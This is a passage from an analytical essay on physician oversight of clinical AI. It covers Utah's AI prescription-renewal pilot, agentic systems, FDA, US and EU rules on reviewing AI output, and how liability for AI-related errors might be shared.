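These results can be used to estimate how much work phase three would save. The published results don't include review times, so the estimate assumes that a physician needs three minutes to check a recommended renewal and ten to decide an escalated case. It also assumes that the system keeps escalating 28% of requests and that auditors check 10% of its renewals.

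| Per 1,000 requests | Sign-off on every renewal | Escalation plus a 10% audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renewals checked | 720 | 72 |
| Minutes spent checking them | 2,160 | 216 |
| Minutes spent on escalated cases | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Total minutes | 4,960 | 3,016 |
| Disputed renewals a physician sees | 65 | 6 or 7 |

Checking a tenth of the renewals cuts the total time by only 39%, because escalated cases take most of it. At these rates, physicians would spend 870 minutes on escalations they considered unnecessary. Reducing those would save almost half as much time as ending sign-off, and every renewal would still have a reviewer. But a system adjusted to escalate less often might also stop escalating some cases that need a physician.

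There is still financial pressure to drop sign-off. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the company's initial fee as $4 per renewal. If a physician's time costs $120 an hour, a three-minute check would cost $6, and the service would lose money on every renewal checked.

### The dispute with Utah's medical board

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It complained that the state had made the agreement without consulting the board, and warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

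The office's reply was a good answer about phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to phase three. The reply also doesn't address what the reviewing physician knows. She may approve a renewal using the patient's own account and a list of prescriptions, without the examination findings and test results in the clinic's record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to require access to that record and compares the pilot with ordinary renewals. The comparison is fair, since a busy practice may renew a drug without speaking to the patient. The state later listed better use of health records among its improvements to the pilot, and removed one drug.

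Physician groups remained worried, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the program grew anyway. By October, it included pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had joined.

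Legion's system renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires it to pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. These triggers are sensible but work only if the patient mentions the problem and the system recognizes it. A physician who knew the patient might notice that he sounded unlike himself, even if he didn't mention a problem.

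### When a system acts instead of advising

Doctronic's system already carries out several steps in a row, and other systems may soon do much more. An "agentic" system plans a series of actions and uses other software to carry them out. For example, after an abnormal blood test, it might order a repeat test, book an appointment, change a prescription and write to the patient.

With ordinary decision support, nothing happens until the clinician acts on the advice, whereas an agentic system may have acted several times before the clinician reviews its work. If such a system performs five steps for each patient, gets each step right 98% of the time, and makes unrelated errors, about one patient in ten would experience at least one error.

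An early error can also be hard to spot when later steps build on it. If a system misreads 50 mg on a photographed label as 5 mg, it may then check the wrong dose, ask suitable questions about it and write a consistent summary. A physician who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice the error. Doctronic's comparison with Surescripts records should catch many such mistakes, and would be more useful than a second reading of the photograph, because the records come from a separate source.

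A hospital has to choose which steps in the AI system's sequence of actions need a clinician's approval. Requiring approval for every step would remove most of the benefit. It makes more sense to require it before steps that are dangerous or hard to reverse, such as changing a dose, and to let the system book appointments without approval. The clinician also needs a record of each action and a way to stop the remaining steps in time, since canceling a prescription doesn't help much once the pharmacy has dispensed it.

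*Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 physicians and nurses in Germany. The interviewees expected agentic AI to reduce routine paperwork but add monitoring, checking and handling of exceptions. They also expected to remain responsible for the actions they delegated to it. Most were predicting rather than describing experience, so the interviews can't show how much work these systems will save. But the worry about responsibility is reasonable, because a clinician could have to answer for a decision she didn't know the system had made.

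### The FDA's test for decision support

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the software must support health professionals, and it can't analyze medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. Software that meets these and the Act's other conditions can reach hospitals without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

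The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The 2022 version had generally treated software that gave one recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. Under the revision, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the exemption's other conditions. This removes an incentive to add poor options to a list. It also makes the clinician's ability to review the basis for a recommendation more important, since she may not be shown any alternatives.

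Independent review is realistic when software applies a simple rule. If it recommends a lower dose because of poor kidney function, a physician can check the kidney test and the dosing table. But a language model's recommendation may draw on patterns that nobody can inspect. The explanation and links displayed with it don't fully solve this, because checking them properly can mean redoing the research.

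The FDA's guidance has kept software for time-critical decisions outside the exemption, because a clinician in an emergency may be unable to consider other information. The clinician's workload doesn't affect whether software qualifies, although a physician with 60 drafts to approve in a morning is also short of time, even if none of the patients is in danger.

The exemption also covers only software for professionals. A system that deals directly with patients and acts without a clinician doesn't qualify, but the FDA may not intervene. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the agency declined to comment on Doctronic, calling the issue outside its purview. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thought the agency might leave the matter to the states or step in later.

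### Federal rules on model information

In December 2023, the US health department's office for health information technology finalized a separate federal rule on what clinicians can find out about a model. From 2025, developers of certified record systems had to provide information within those systems, similar to a model card, about the predictive tools they supplied. This included each tool's intended use, its training data, and how developers had tested it for accuracy and fairness.

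In December 2025, the department proposed removing the model-card requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on developers. There is a reasonable case for repeal, because model cards probably do little to help a clinician who has a patient waiting. The best argument for keeping the requirement is that hospital buyers can use the information to choose tools and plan local tests. Without the requirement, a large hospital could still demand this information in its contracts, but a small clinic has much less bargaining power.

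Neither version of the rule would have helped with the chatbots that many clinicians open in a browser, because these aren't part of the certified record system.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both developers and hospitals. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which will include many AI tools that count as medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

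Article 26 covers organizations that use high-risk AI systems, such as hospitals. They must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign people to oversee it. These people must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

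Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Hospitals may need the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU study cited by Dennstädt and colleagues felt ready for their obligations.

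The Act is more specific about the reviewer than US law is, but a hospital could meet the wording of Article 26 and still have poor oversight. For example, it might appoint a trained physician with full authority to overrule a model, then give her 200 drafts a day, which would take ten hours to read at three minutes each. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time, but the Act doesn't set a minimum. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still made worse diagnoses after receiving bad advice.

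The three sets of rules address different parts of the reviewer's task:

| Rule | Time | Information | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA exemption | Excludes time-critical decisions | Basis of each recommendation | Takes it for granted |
| US model-information rule | Not covered | Facts about the model as a whole | Takes it for granted |
| EU AI Act | At most implied by "support" | System's limits and how to interpret its output | Requires competence and training |

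None of them requires anyone to measure how often reviewers catch errors. A regulator could ask a hospital to test its reviewers with known errors and report the detection rate, much as it asks a laboratory to show that its blood tests are accurate. This would be more useful than a document stating that a clinician is in charge.

Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Control*, argue that human oversight of every output is neither practical nor always necessary, and that oversight should be proportional to the possible harm. Under that approach, a hospital might audit appointment reminders and require sign-off on drug doses. This would let clinicians spend more time on each high-risk output. But the possible harm depends on the patient as well as the task. Renewing a blood pressure drug is usually routine, but it could be dangerous for someone who has just become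 pregnant.

### Discipline and lawsuits

If a patient is still harmed, a state medical board in the United States can discipline the physician or take away her license. Separately, a court can order someone to compensate the patient.

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards took the position in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* that a physician who uses AI is responsible for that use and should answer for any harm that results. The physician should also be able to give reasons for following or rejecting the AI's recommendation. This guidance is for state medical boards and doesn't determine how a court would divide the cost of an injury.

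According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract. Injured patients can still sue the company, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state offices that signed the agreement. The company also has malpractice insurance that holds its system to the same standard as a physician.

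Courts normally ask whether a physician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have, but it is unclear what that standard means for software. Michelle Mello of Stanford said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't worked out who is liable, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Until they do, experiments with mock jurors are some of the best evidence on how such cases might go.

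### How jurors judge physicians who use AI

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), with a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a case in which a patient was harmed after treatment. An AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected its advice.

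When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly if she had accepted its advice. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect her in the same way. Participants did not see following an unusual recommendation as far riskier for the physician than ignoring it, although physicians might expect that they would.

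Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues studied missed diagnoses in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). Participants read about a radiologist who failed to see a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan, then judged whether she had met her duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
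| Radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants judged a radiologist who overruled a correct AI much more harshly than one who made the same mistake without AI. The radiologist got little protection from the fact that the AI had also missed the problem. In the brain bleed case, participants were more sympathetic when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms, which suggests that defense lawyers should present such figures in court.

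These judgments could encourage physicians to follow AI too readily. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only ten show a real problem. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 89 of the 90 false alarms will get no credit in court, because none of those patients has a reason to sue. If she wrongly dismisses one of the ten real problems, a jury may conclude that she ignored a correct warning. Her safest legal course is to order more tests for every flagged patient, at the patients' expense.

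Participants in both experiments answered alone after reading a short description. Real jurors hear from expert witnesses and deliberate together, and many cases settle before trial. The results are better evidence of which way AI advice shifts opinion than of how often a physician would lose a case.

### Should the physician answer for the model's mistakes?

One argument for holding the physician responsible is that she is usually the last person who can stop an error before it reaches the patient, and she may have information the model lacks. Liability also gives her more reason to read drafts carefully. Patients benefit from having one identifiable person to ask for an explanation. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine involves "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as reaching an answer.

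Physicians are also responsible for other tools they don't fully understand. A surgeon can't inspect the chemistry of an anesthetic, but she must know when to use it and when to stop. A physician who chooses an unapproved chatbot, gives it an incomplete patient history and copies its answer into the record should bear most of the blame for any resulting harm.

Liability encourages care only if physicians are able to be more careful, which weakens this argument. Many errors are undetectable to a reviewer who has only a few minutes to read a fluent draft. In the simulation with message drafts, only one of 20 primary care physicians fixed all four drafts that contained errors. Holding the other 19 liable would compensate some patients, but it probably wouldn't have made the errors easier to find.

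How well review works depends heavily on what hospitals and developers do. A hospital chooses the tool, decides how many drafts each physician must read, and can measure how many errors each one misses. A developer can correct a fault for every patient at once. Suppose a hospital doubles the number of drafts per physician to save money, and physicians miss more errors as a result. If only the physicians pay for the injuries, the hospital keeps the savings and has little reason to change its policy.

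If responsibility is shared, a patient might have to sue a physician, a hospital and a software company, each of which blames the other two. Developers may also write contracts that pass their share back to the hospital. One option would be to let the patient claim the full amount from the hospital, which could then recover part of it from a developer whose model was faulty or a physician who was careless. The hospital can find out what went wrong more easily than the patient can, since it has the logs.

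On balance, the case for sharing responsibility is stronger, with each party's share depending on what it could have done to prevent the harm. When a physician has enough time to review the output before signing off and the mistake is visible, most of the responsibility would fall on her. In delayed review, she should answer for what she could see in the transcript, and the developer should answer for any question its system should have asked but didn't. In phase three of the Utah pilot, no physician would see most renewals, so the company that runs the system should answer for them.
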